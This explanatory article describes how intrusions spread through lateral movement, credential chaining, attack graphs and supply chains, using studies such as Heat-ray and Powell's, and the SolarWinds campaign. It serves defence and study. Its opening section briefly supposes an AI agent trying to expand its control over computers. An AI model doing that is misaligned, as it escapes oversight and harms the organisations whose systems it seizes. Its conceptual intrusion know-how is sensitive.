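# How intrusion footholds compound through lateral movement and supply chains

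## What is a foothold, and what would it mean for footholds to compound?

A computer intrusion begins when someone takes control of a computer or an account without permission. Security specialists call the first system or account that an intruder controls inside an organisation a foothold. In a serious intrusion into a company or a public body, the intruder seldom stops there, but uses something found on the first computer to get into a second, and then continues to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *advanced persistent threat* for the most capable class of attacker. Its glossary lists "establishing and extending footholds" among that attacker's typical aims, whether to steal information, to disrupt the organisation's work or to be in position to do so later.

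How far an intruder can extend a foothold depends on whether each access makes the next one easier or harder to get. One careless click could lead to the loss of thousands of computers if access gets easier, but only to about a month of disruption at one firm if it gets harder. This also applies to AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over many steps with little human direction. An agent that tried to expand its control over computers would have to get past the same logins and defenders as a human intruder.

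### One office, four steps

Suppose an accounts clerk at a freight company with 600 employees opens an attachment that looks like an invoice, and a stranger gains control of her laptop. The laptop is the foothold. The stranger can read her files and mail and use her credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, key, ticket or token. The clerk typed her password at nine o'clock and will not type it again until tomorrow, because the laptop keeps a ticket that proves who she is. The Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) explain in *Heat-ray* that identity services normally give a computer the authority to act for whoever has logged in to it, so anyone who takes over the computer gets that authority too.

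The clerk uses the company's invoice server every day, and the intruder logs in to it with her credential. This is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system or account to another in the same organisation or its partners. Little about it looks odd, since the records show the clerk's account opening her usual program. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that legitimate credentials and the tools already on a network may be stealthier than remote-access tools that the intruder brings.

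So far the intruder can only look up invoices on the server, because the clerk's account has few privileges, the rights that come with an account. But someone configured the server carelessly two years ago, and the mistake lets an ordinary user take control of the whole machine. The intruder uses it to do so, then steals the credential of an IT administrator who logged in this morning to fix a fault and has not logged out. That credential lets the intruder install software on nearly every computer in the company. Both steps are examples of privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that the compromised account did not have.

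The maker of the invoicing program does its repairs through one of the computers that the administrator's account can access. An engineer from that firm has left a credential on it that also works at her own office. The intruder uses the credential to get in there, finds the system that prepares updates for the program, and adds a backdoor to the next update. The firm's 400 customers receive the update from the usual place in the usual form and install it, as they should.

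In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims through a product, update or service they trust. Official definitions are wider. NIST's definition of *supply chain attack* includes weaknesses in the victim's own logistics, and MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) extends to counterfeit goods and intercepted shipments. MITRE adds, though, that attackers who want to run their own software on other people's machines have often targeted legitimate programs and their update channels.

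Apart from the clerk's click and one bad setting, everyone in this story had a decent reason for what they did. The clerk needs the invoices, the administrator needs broad rights over machines to repair them, and the supplier's engineer needs access from outside. Dunagan and colleagues argued that large organisations had no tools to show them when many such grants of access, each reasonable to the person who made it, added up to an unacceptable risk.

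### Why the first machine is rarely the prize

Intruders get in where it is easiest, and a clerk who opens fifty attachments a day is an easier target than the finance director's locked-down payment terminal. Organisations keep what is valuable where few accounts can open it, so the first machine an intruder gets into tends not to be the one they want. Powell (2019) writes in *The epidemiology of lateral movement* that the first system usually does not hold the data the intruder wants, and that the first account may have no access to the system that does.

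*Hopper* (2021) presents a system that uses this to detect intruders. In many real attacks, the intruders moved to get credentials and machines that their foothold could not reach. Employees doing ordinary work log in under their own names to machines they have permission to use. A chain of logins is therefore suspicious if it switches to a more powerful account and ends at a machine that the person who started it has no permission to use. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) still describes attackers as moving through the local network "to find more valuable hosts and data".

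For some intruders, however, the foothold is enough, and going deeper would only add risk. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It describes spies who break into the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a network and intercept the data and passwords that pass through them.

### Compounding, accumulation and diminishing returns

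The sequence in the freight company is an example of what Dunagan and colleagues called an identity snowball attack, a practice they trace back to the first internet worm. The intruder uses the identities of the people logged in to one machine to take over more machines, finds other people logged in there, and repeats. Compounding means that the gain per step increases with size, just as a snowball picks up more snow per turn as it gets bigger. People also speak of snowballs when they only mean that something has become large, which is not enough for compounding.

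Access compounds when each new access raises the expected amount of further access. Write H for everything that the intruder holds at some moment, and g(H) for the number of further systems and accounts that the intruder can expect to gain in the following week. Now add one more access, x. Access compounds if

g(H + x) > g(H)

If the two sides are equal, the intruder merely accumulates access. The total grows at a steady pace, and new access does not change that pace. If the left side is smaller, returns diminish. The total may still grow, but each gain reduces what the intruder can expect to gain next. "Expected" refers to the average over what the intruder might find, since any particular laptop may turn out to be useless.

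Three hypothetical intruders, who each start with one account, illustrate the difference. Ada sends phishing emails to strangers and gains one new account a week, however many she already holds. Each account Ben holds leads him to one new account every week. Cleo finds a list of passwords on her first day and tries the most promising ones first.

| Accounts held | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
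|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (accumulation) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben (compounding) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Cleo (diminishing returns) | 1 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 16 |

After four weeks Ben and Cleo hold the same number of accounts, but Ben can expect sixteen more next week and Cleo can expect one at most. To tell them apart, we need to know the order in which the gains came, and preferably also what made each gain possible. Gains can also speed up for reasons unrelated to what the intruder already holds. If someone publishes a flaw in a widely used program, an intruder may take fifty machines in a week without help from any earlier gain. This fast accumulation will stop when the flaw is fixed.

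Returns can diminish because a second clerk's account gives access to mostly the same systems as the first, and because a company has a limited number of computers. Defensive friction can also reduce returns. It includes anything that slows further expansion, increases the resources it requires, or makes it less certain or easier to detect. Examples are separate passwords for separate systems and a colleague who questions why the administrator was working at three in the morning.

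Which tendency is stronger depends largely on who can log in to what. An authentication graph maps which systems and accounts can log in to which others, with arrows showing direction. Direction matters because access may run only one way, as when the freight company's administrator can log in to the clerk's laptop but the clerk cannot log in to his. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) credits Dunagan and colleagues with starting this line of work on office networks, and describes analysing such maps, usually called attack graphs, as standard practice in large organisations.

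Two such maps give very different impressions of how far an intruder could spread. Dunagan and colleagues drew theirs from the logins and permissions of one very large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. They calculated the possible routes without attacking anything. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an intruder could in principle have reached more than 1,000 others. After they removed needless permissions and logins from the map, that was true of only 41 in 1,000. Powell mapped a network of some 3,400 systems and found that the average system led to just under three others, even assuming that credential theft always succeeds and goes unnoticed. His figure covers only the standing rights of local administrator accounts. It leaves out the credentials that visiting users leave behind when they log in, which the 2007 map included and which Powell analyses later.

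The organisations also differ greatly in size, so we cannot tell from the contrast which picture is typical, and Powell warns that his numbers describe one network and are of no general interest. Both figures measure reach rather than compounding. An intruder with one administrator's credential might open 1,000 machines in a single step, but that enormous gain would not compound if the intruder found nothing new on any of them.

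### Four things that can grow

The measure g(H) above counts the systems and accounts an intruder can access. An intruder can also gain higher privileges, keep access for longer, or be able to achieve more with it. Any of these four can increase without the others, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the rest.

The number of systems reached is the easiest to count. Defenders track how soon it starts to rise by measuring breakout time, the time between the first intrusion and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company reporting on its own data, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Seven years earlier, Powell cited an estimate of two hours. A short breakout time gives defenders little time to catch the intruder on the first machine. Because breakout time covers only the first move, it doesn't measure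 whether later moves get easier.

Privilege goes up in jumps. Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, describe intruders who use one trusted account against other trusted users and gain higher and higher privileges. At the freight company, the big jump came when the intruder held two machines. Fifty more clerks' laptops would have made the number of systems held twenty-six times as large without adding any privilege. Privilege stops rising once an intruder holds an account with full rights over a company's network, even if there are hundreds of machines still to enter.

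The usual measure of duration is dwell time, the time between the first intrusion and its detection. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's cases in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Access can outlast detection, because defenders still have to evict the intruder, which means removing them from the systems and accounts they hold and cancelling the stolen credentials. Kutscher describes malicious software on network devices that routinely survives the standard clean-up. Trying to hold more systems can shorten an intruder's access. Powell notes that an intruder has to keep exceptionally quiet to have time to find anything, and every additional login risks detection.

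The measure that matters most to the victim is what the intruder can achieve, which is only loosely related to the other measures. To a thief, the freight company's 600 laptops may be worth less than the one account that approves payments, and a second account with the same power adds little to the first. The potential harm also depends on who holds the access. Kutscher reports that some criminals specialise in gaining footholds and hand them to other groups, which go on to extortion. The new holder can do far more harm with the foothold, even if it includes no additional machines. The median time from first access to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

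### Exposed organisations and deep compromises

Suppose that 100 of the supplier's 400 customers never install the update. Another 290 install it, but the intruder never looks at them. The intruder looks at the remaining ten, loses interest in seven, and moves on to other machines and accounts inside the other three.

A newspaper would probably report an attack on 400 organisations. That figure correctly counts the exposed organisations, which trusted the supplier and either received the tampered product or were reachable, whether or not anyone used the access. Only three suffered a deep compromise, an intrusion in which the attacker used the access to go further inside.

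The gap can be deliberate. MITRE notes that attackers may send malicious software to a broad set of customers and then follow up only with specific victims. The gap also appears in the best-known case, the SolarWinds intrusion. HSToday reported that White House official Anne Neuberger said of it in February 2021 that "the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises".

Her word "known" matters because investigators can usually work out who received an update, but they find a deep compromise only where the intruder left traces and somebody looked for them. The smaller number is therefore less certain. The 290 customers whom the intruder ignored are still at risk, because each has a way in that the intruder could use later unless someone closes it.

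The number of exposed organisations is the number of possible starting points for the intruder, and the number of deep compromises is how many of those led to further access. A single customer can matter more for compounding than all the others if it makes software of its own, because the intruder could tamper with that software and reach its users. MITRE calls this a "second-order" supply-chain compromise.

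## How does one stolen login lead to the next machine?

The intruder at the freight company used stored credentials instead of guessing passwords. The invoice server held an administrator's credential and the clerk's laptop held hers, and together they gave access to almost every system in the building. Computers store credentials for good reasons, so the problem is hard to eliminate.

### Why a computer holds proof of its user's identity

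An office worker might use her mail, a shared folder and a printer queue, each on a different server that has to verify her identity. With single sign-on, she types her password once, and her computer then authenticates her to the other servers. To do this, it must store something they accept as proof of her identity, and keep it even while she is away from her desk.

Kerberos, the default login system on Windows networks since 2000, uses two kinds of ticket. As Dunagan and colleagues describe it, Alice's computer uses her password to get a general ticket from a central server, and stores it. When she wants to change a file on Bob's machine, her computer sends the general ticket to the central server and gets back a narrow one. The narrow ticket proves to Bob's machine that the request is made on Alice's behalf, but it can't be used to pose as Alice on any other machine.

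This protects Alice from Bob's machine but not from her own, which must be able to get new tickets without prompting her. Anyone who controls her computer can also get tickets for every machine she is allowed to use. Dunagan and colleagues stress that such an intruder exploits no weakness in Kerberos, so there is no flaw for a software update to fix. According to Powell, the general ticket lasts seven days by default, with a renewal every ten hours.

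Powell lists three places where a Windows computer may keep credentials. A permanent database holds those of the computer's own accounts, and working memory holds those of whoever is logged in. A third store holds those of people who have logged in before, so they can log in when the central server is down. The credentials a remote user leaves on a machine depend on how they connect. Someone who opens a shared folder normally leaves at most a limited-use ticket there, while someone who controls the machine's screen and keyboard remotely may leave a general-purpose one.

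### Going round the loop

The identity snowball works through what Powell calls credential chaining. An intruder uses a stolen credential to get into a machine, which may hold another credential that opens the next one. If the new machine holds nothing useful, the intruder can wait for somebody else to log in and steal that person's credential.

Each pass through the loop has two requirements. The stolen account needs administrator rights on the next machine, because an ordinary user cannot normally read other people's credentials. The next machine also has to hold a credential that gives access to something new. An intruder who takes over fifty laptops maintained by the same technician may find the technician's credential on every one, but the last forty-nine copies give no further access.

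An essay from Microsoft gives an example in which hundreds of people log in to one shared server. An intruder who controls the server can collect their credentials over time. Two of these people are administrators, each on a different workstation. On each workstation, the intruder finds another person logged in who is an administrator of the company's most valuable machine. The intruder therefore has two separate routes from the shared server to that machine, and closing one leaves the other open.

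Sometimes one stolen login is enough to reach every workstation. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report from a security company that sells software for finding such routes, describes networks where every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, in some cases for years. Nobody noticed because the staff had no reason to use rights they didn't know they had, but an intruder who took over one of their accounts used them at once.

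### What an administrator leaves behind

Most large companies manage their accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for recording who may do what on a network. Good practice is to divide the network into tiers, with the accounts and servers that control the directory at the top and ordinary laptops at the bottom. Control should run only downwards, so that a top-tier administrator can repair a clerk's laptop but nobody can use that laptop to take over the administrator's account.

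The top administrator can reverse this by logging in to the laptop. While he is logged in, his credential is on it, and whoever controls the laptop can act as him. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* draws such a login as an "upstream" arrow on a map where every arrow should point down. The login changes no permissions, so a review of permissions would find nothing wrong. SpecterOps makes the same point by distinguishing an access graph, which records which accounts may use which machines, from an attack graph, which also shows that control of a machine can bring control of the accounts logged in to it.

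An intruder can also reach the top tier through the accounts of people who have no access to it. In another of Microsoft's examples, Bob manages the central directory server from his own workstation. Anyone else with administrator rights on that workstation could take over Bob's account and then the server. So could an intruder on any machine where one of those people is logged in. Microsoft concludes that the workstation needs as much protection as the server, which is expensive for a desktop computer.

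Such routes seem to be common. *Practical Graph Optimisation* cites a 2025 figure from Atkinson that about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one route to the top tier. The figure reflects possible routes rather than actual intrusions, and it doesn't measure how long an intruder would need to find a route.

### Five points and four arrows

Take five points from the freight company and join them with arrows, where each arrow means that control of one point gives a login to the next:

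clerk's laptop → clerk's account → invoice server → administrator's account → payments server

An intruder who controls the laptop can use the clerk's account because she is logged in. Her account gives the intruder access to the invoice server because she works with it every day. On that server, the intruder can use the administrator's account because he hasn't logged out, and his account gives access to the payments server because he maintains it. This works if a login is enough to take over a machine, as it was on the carelessly configured invoice server.

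An intruder on the laptop can reach all four other points. The clerk's account leads to three, the next point to two, and the one after that to one, so there are ten pairs in which one point leads to another.

| Arrow removed | Pairs left | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| Laptop → clerk's account | 6 | The clerk cannot log in |
| Clerk's account → invoice server | 4 | The clerk cannot look up invoices |
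| Invoice server → administrator's account | 4 | The administrator must do repairs another way |
| Administrator's account → payments server | 6 | Somebody else must maintain the payments server |

Two of the changes leave only four pairs, but one of those changes stops the clerk from doing her job. The best arrow to remove is the one from the invoice server to the administrator's account. The administrator keeps all his rights and only has to make his repairs with a remote management tool that leaves a narrow ticket on the server instead of a general one. An intruder on the laptop can then reach only the clerk's account and the invoice server.

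A real map usually has several routes between two points, so removing one arrow may achieve nothing. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that choosing the best arrows to block is NP-hard on general graphs, so no known method is fast on every large map. The paper's method relies on the structure that office networks tend to have. The intruder's problem is easier, because one route is enough. Attackers already use the same mapping software as administrators to find the route with the fewest steps, which gives them the fewest chances to fail or be noticed.

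### Which arrows matter in a very large organisation

Heat-ray, a program that Dunagan and colleagues built, looks for arrows worth removing. They tried it on the organisation they had mapped in 2007. The map had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups of accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. In each round, the program searched for small sets of arrows that many of the shortest routes used, and proposed up to 900 changes. The researchers accepted or rejected these changes, and the program used their answers to estimate which others would be acceptable.

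In the first round, 78 changes cut the share of machines that led to more than 1,000 others from 98.1% to 45.3%. Nine took administrator rights away from groups that were far too large, some with thousands of members. The other 69 concerned automated scripts that administrators had written to install updates or check files. These scripts logged in to every machine with the same powerful account, which exposed a credential for all the machines on each one. A safer script creates a temporary account on each machine, does its work and deletes the account. The researchers rewrote one script this way, adding fewer than 20 lines of code.

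Later rounds mostly restricted where people with powerful accounts could log in. Each needed more than 200 such changes and achieved less than the earlier rounds. After ten rounds, 41 machines in 1,000 were left, which is the 96% reduction the paper reports. Choosing 1,745 changes from 9,000 proposals took under three hours of work and computing, though carrying them out would have taken longer.

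Simple rules did much worse. Taking administrator rights away from the groups with the widest combination of members and machines left just over 500 starting machines in 1,000. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left almost 780, and both rules together left about 240. A single arrow can carry a large share of the routes even if it looks harmless on its own.

An intruder could still reach many machines even if computers discarded credentials quickly, because new people keep logging in and each brings a fresh credential. Dunagan and colleagues tested this by assuming that every general ticket disappeared immediately after login and that no login was repeated after the days they observed. From the median starting machine, an intruder could reach more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

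The 96% was calculated on a map, and the researchers decided which changes were workable, using guidelines they had drawn up with the organisation's administrators. For confidentiality, they published no number above 1,000, about half a percent of the machines. We therefore know that nearly every machine could start a large spread in 2007, but not whether that spread could reach one machine in a hundred or all of them. They could not eliminate the last 41, because people with powerful accounts have to log in somewhere.

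### From three machines to 373

Dunagan and colleagues included logins from the start, so their result doesn't show how much difference the logins made. Powell drew his map twice, once without logins and once with them.

The first map covered only local administrators' standing rights. It had 3,389 systems and 8,747 arrows. On average, a system led to 2.9 others, 2.6 of them directly, so repeating the loop added only about 0.3. Roughly a quarter of the systems had no connection to any other. Powell judged that it was hard to move around this network by chaining credentials.

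He then added a week of administrators' active sessions, when they were logged in and their credentials were available. Only 362 systems, about a tenth, held an administrator's credential, but the number of arrows rose to 547,334, and the average system now led to 373 others out of 3,601. (The total differs because Powell counts machines with identical connections as one.) These administrators belonged to groups with rights over much of the network, and each session gave all those rights to the machine where it took place. If an administrator who can open 2,000 machines logs in to a laptop, the laptop gains 2,000 arrows.

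Chaining also mattered much more on the second map. The average system had direct arrows to 152 of the 373 systems, so it could reach about 221 only through other systems.

But 373 is an average, raised by a few starting points that led to most of the network. It overstates how far an intruder could get from an ordinary laptop, because most starting points led almost nowhere. Of about 2,000 local administrator accounts, only 35 could reach any administrator's session at all.

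Powell calculated the odds that phishing a workstation user would put an intruder one step from the highest privilege. The network had 35 sessions of top-tier administrators. On 149 other systems, a lower-level administrator was logged in whose credential opened a machine with one of those sessions on it. Of these systems, 78 were among the network's 1,877 workstations, so an intruder who phished one workstation user at random had a 4% chance of landing on one of them. Sending more phishing emails takes little effort, and with 25 randomly chosen workstations, the chance of landing on at least one of the 78 rises to about 65%.

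### What the countermeasures changed

Powell tested two general remedies by redrawing the maps. One was to stop each computer's own accounts from logging in to other computers. On the first map, this cut the average reach from 2.9 systems to 1.9, but the effect on the worst machines was uneven. Two workstations had each led to 80 systems. One reached most of them through a chain of up to five steps, and the remedy cut its reach to three systems. The other had direct access to 73 systems and still led to 67 afterwards. The remedy doesn't change rights that people get through group membership, so it is better at breaking long chains than at removing broad access.

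No single account in the long chain had an alarming amount of access, and Powell found the fault in the sequence of accounts as a whole. An administrator could have split the 80 systems into two separate clusters by removing three permissions.

His other remedy was Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps users' reusable credentials off the machines they log in to remotely. With the feature on every system, the average reach on the second map fell from 373 to 270, and the number of systems one step below a more powerful session fell from 348 to 262. Exposed top-tier sessions fell from 35 to 25, and the number of systems one step from them fell from 149 to 94. But a phisher's chance of hitting a workstation one step from the top stayed at 4%, because the systems that the feature made safe were mostly servers.

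A company could also change when its administrators log in. Powell found that almost all the top-tier administrators logged in to lower-tier machines, most often ones that one group of lower-tier administrators could also access. An intruder who stole an account from that group could reach about 3,000 more systems. Powell suggests scheduling these logins so that administrators of different tiers are never one step apart at the same time, but he did not calculate how much this would help.

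### If somebody might notice

All these numbers assume that stealing a credential always works and that nobody sees it happen. Powell drops the second assumption in his last model. Each new access carries a 10% chance of detection, and detection ends the intrusion. The chance that defenders have caught the intruder after n accesses is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 19% after two accesses, 27% after three and 65% after ten. (Powell's own text gives 18% for two and 24% for three, which does not quite fit his 10%.) He did not measure the 10%. It is a setting that defenders can adjust, and the model also assumes that they remove a detected intruder completely, which is often harder in practice.

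The model is meant to help defenders decide where to look. About 230 systems on Powell's network could reach a top-tier session, too many to watch closely, but seven of them lay on unusually many of the shortest routes. Powell calls such machines gatekeepers, and a team could concentrate on them. When he applied the detection model to the routes to a mail server, the number of gatekeepers fell from five to two. An intruder who starts far away will probably be caught before getting close, so the last machines before the target matter most.

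Powell studied one network in one week, and other networks can differ widely. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) used 30 days of real logins at three organisations to map their networks, then simulated intruders trying to get from an ordinary machine to the server that controls the network. They succeeded about 53% of the time in a network of 100 machines, 0.5% in one of 2,039, and 98% at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had 14,813 machines with many connections between them. The strictest limit on the number of powerful credentials stopped every attack on the smallest network but made no difference at Los Alamos.

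The contrast is more informative than the percentages, because Freitas and colleagues did not know where the powerful credentials were and scattered them at random. They also let the intruder enter any machine one level above their best credential, and assumed that nobody was watching for intruders. That last assumption matters a lot. Even in the set-up with the shortest routes, successful intruders passed through 18 machines on average. At Powell's 10% chance of detection per access, defenders would catch an intruder on such a route about 85% of the time.

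### Cloud tokens and service accounts

Online services also need to remember who a user is. When a person signs in with a password and a code from her phone, the service gives her browser a token, which the browser sends with each later request. Anyone who copies the token can act as her until it expires or someone cancels it. The phone code doesn't stop them, because the service has already asked for it. SpecterOps distinguishes identities at rest from identities in transit, and argues that companies protect the stored account and the login but neglect the session that follows.

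Programs need identities too. A program uses a service account to do things like copy files to a backup overnight. Nobody may be there to type a password, so the credential has to be stored where the program can use it. The scripts that Heat-ray singled out created much the same problem in an office network. In the cloud, the arrows on the map are often permissions. If one program is allowed to take on the role of another, anyone who controls the first can use the rights of the second.

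Estimates of the number of machine identities vary too widely to be of much use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) collects several from industry reports, one of which found 144 machine identities for each human one, while another found only 20. The reports are almost certainly counting different things. Knowing what a machine identity is allowed to do is more useful, since an intruder who steals one with no rights beyond its task can do little else with it.

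Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions developers had granted with those the code appeared to need in 789 open-source applications written for Amazon's cloud. The applications consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand, each with a set of permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed. On average, applications needed 2.4 permissions and had 683. The average granted was so high largely because some developers used a wildcard, a symbol that grants every permission of a certain kind at once. Seven applications had permission to take every possible action on everything in the account.

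The excess permissions often come from functions sharing one set, as all the functions did in 88.6% of the applications. The researchers describe a task-list program with five functions that each needed one permission but had six, so the function that displayed the tasks could also delete them. An intruder who took over that function would get the rights of the other four without stealing anything else.

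The permissions most relevant to how access spreads are those that let a function acquire further privileges. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 93 applications that had them and 19 that needed them. (They give the 93 as 18.8%, but 93 of 789 is about 12%.) The study covers public code rather than companies' private systems, and its software cannot detect needs that arise through some third-party components, so a few of the "excess" permissions may be necessary. The study shows that many functions could gain more privileges, but it does not measure how many further identities an attacker could reach from a stolen one, so the cloud figures include no equivalent of Powell's 373.

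Permissions also change, so a map of them made on one day can miss the most dangerous ones. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) gives the example of a service account that can only read data today but has repeatedly been given full ownership rights in the past. An audit would rate it as harmless, but Parisel argues that the rating should reflect the highest level in the account's recurring cycle. In one large organisation's Microsoft cloud, he found persistent cycles in which privileges rose more directly than they fell. Most of the paper is theory, and one organisation cannot show how common such cycles are. But an intruder who holds such an account may be able to gain more access without finding a second credential, by keeping the first one until somebody raises its privileges again.

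## Why did SolarWinds' 18,000 tainted downloads lead to fewer than 100 deeper intrusions?

A supply-chain compromise can give an intruder thousands of footholds at once. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor and manage their networks. In the spring of 2020 it released Orion updates that contained a backdoor. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, but the intruders seem to have targeted fewer than 100 of them.

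### Into the supplier's build system

By May 2021, SolarWinds still did not know how the intruders had got in. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company named three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or a message that tricked an employee. It did find that the intruders had used stolen credentials to study its development systems and office email for at least nine months before October 2019, so they had been inside since about January of that year. TechTarget noted that the company had earlier dated the first suspicious activity to September 2019.

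In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could add code to Orion. Programmers keep a product's source code in a shared store, and an automated build system turns it into the program customers install. The intruders added their code during the build and didn't change the stored source, so a programmer who reread the source would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds then signed the finished updates as usual. A digital signature shows that a file comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Both were true of the tainted updates, so customers reasonably trusted them, but a signature can't show that the build was clean. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three.

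The tainted versions of Orion came out between March and June 2020, so only customers who installed an update in those months were at risk.

Orion was an unusually good place for an intruder to start. In its alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains that administrators commonly give Orion broad privileges so that it can monitor the whole network. An intruder who came in through Orion could therefore start with the kind of access that the stranger at the freight company had to steal from an administrator.

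### The check-in

The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after a customer installed the update, then contacted an internet address that the attackers controlled. *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* (2021), by the network-security firm Netresec, reports that the backdoor first sent the name of the organisation's internal network, and later a list of the security products it had found. The attackers could tell it to keep waiting, stop for good, or prepare for further instructions.

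Tainted installations waited by default. Netresec describes one that checked in on 4 July 2020, reported its network's name and a security product, and repeatedly received instructions to wait. Three days later the attackers, having looked at this foothold in a real organisation, gave it up by sending a command to stop.

The attackers carried out the deeper intrusions by hand. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and started working inside the chosen networks in May. They installed a second tool on each machine and kept it as separate from the Orion backdoor as they could. According to Microsoft, they considered the backdoor "too valuable to lose" and didn't want a defender who found the second tool to be able to trace it back to SolarWinds.

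After that, the intruders relied mostly on credentials. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how they moved through networks using multiple stolen credentials and removed their backdoors once they could log in like employees. By then, an organisation could have deleted every tainted file and still had the intruders in its network.

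### How the intruders forged proof of identity

Single sign-on can also cover outside services, such as cloud email. The organisation's own identity system issues a token that identifies the user, and signs it with a key. The email service checks the signature and accepts the rest of the token without verifying it.

In some networks, the intruders gained enough control over Active Directory to get this signing key. They could then create tokens for any user. CISA calls these tokens "unauthorized but valid" because the signature was genuine but no login had taken place. Defenders could sometimes spot them by looking for tokens with no matching login in the organisation's records.

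A stolen token of this kind usually expires after an hour. An intruder with the signing key can create a new token whenever the old one expires, including one in someone else's name.

Suppose the freight company had used Orion, and an intruder had stolen the company's signing key in June. In December the company hears about the backdoor, disconnects the Orion server and rebuilds it. The key is separate from Orion, so the email service still accepts anything signed with it, and the intruder can keep reading the finance director's mail until the company replaces the key.

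The intruders may have left other ways in besides the key. CISA saw them add their own credentials to accounts that cloud applications use. It also cites a Microsoft report that they set up new trust relationships, which could allow logins through systems outside the organisation's known network. Defenders have to find and cancel each of these separately. CISA therefore advised organisations with forged tokens to treat their whole identity system as compromised, and warned that recovery might mean rebuilding the entire environment. It also told victims to discuss their plans outside the affected network, since the intruders had targeted the email accounts of IT and incident-response staff.

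### One discovery exposes the rest

According to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, was the first to notice the campaign, when it realised that someone had breached its own systems. It announced the breach in early December 2020. On 13 December it reported that the attackers had come in through Orion and published signatures that others could use to search for the same backdoor. The same day, SolarWinds wrote to its Orion customers, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected devices. By then, almost nine months had passed since the first tainted updates, and about 23 months since the intruders had entered SolarWinds.

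The attackers had prepared for one intrusion being discovered by making the second tool different on every machine, so a defender who found one copy could not use it to find the others. They couldn't do this with the backdoor, because it reached thousands of customers in the same signed product and contacted the same internet address from all of them. Once FireEye had identified the backdoor in one network, everyone else could check their own networks for the same signs.

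Some victims had already seen part of the campaign without recognising it. *Robust Indicators of Compromise for SUNBURST* (Hjelmvik, 2021) quotes the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, which had stopped an attempt to load an attack tool onto one of its Orion servers. The company thought this was an isolated incident until 13 December, when it learned that SolarWinds had been compromised.

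The shared address was also a weakness for the attackers. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that Microsoft had taken control of it and should soon have some idea which customers the attack had affected. According to CISA, by 15 December the address returned an answer that prevented any future use of the backdoor. That answer falls in the range that Netresec lists as the attackers' own stop command, so defenders could use it to shut down thousands of footholds at once. The command had no effect where the attackers had already moved to another control server.

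### From 33,000 customers to fewer than 100

SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated 14 December, reported that the company had about 33,000 Orion customers to warn and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tainted version. Three days later, Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020) gave a first count of deeper intrusions, more than 40 among Microsoft's own customers.

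In February 2021, White House official Anne Neuberger said the attackers had compromised at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). SolarWinds estimated in May that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers through the backdoor.

| Date | Source | What was counted | Number | Share of 18,000 |
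|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2020 | SolarWinds | Orion customers warned | about 33,000 | |
| 14 December 2020 | SolarWinds | Possible tainted installations | fewer than 18,000 | 100% |
| 17 December 2020 | Microsoft | Its own customers, attacked further | more than 40 | 0.22% |
| 17 February 2021 | Fox | Agencies and companies compromised | about 109 | 0.61% |
| 7 May 2021 | SolarWinds | Customers hacked through the backdoor | fewer than 100 | under 0.56% |

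Up to 55% of Orion's 33,000 customers were therefore exposed. The attackers intruded further into fewer than one in 180 of those, or about 0.3% of all customers.

Some of the 18,000 customers who downloaded the update never installed it. Others installed it on a server with no internet connection, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds has not said how large these two groups were. If together they made up half of the total, the attackers would have pursued about 1.1% of the customers they could reach.

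Microsoft released its count four days after the campaign became public. It covered only Microsoft's own customers, and the company expected it to grow. According to SecurityWeek, some early reports put the number of breached organisations above 250, but later counts did not support that figure.

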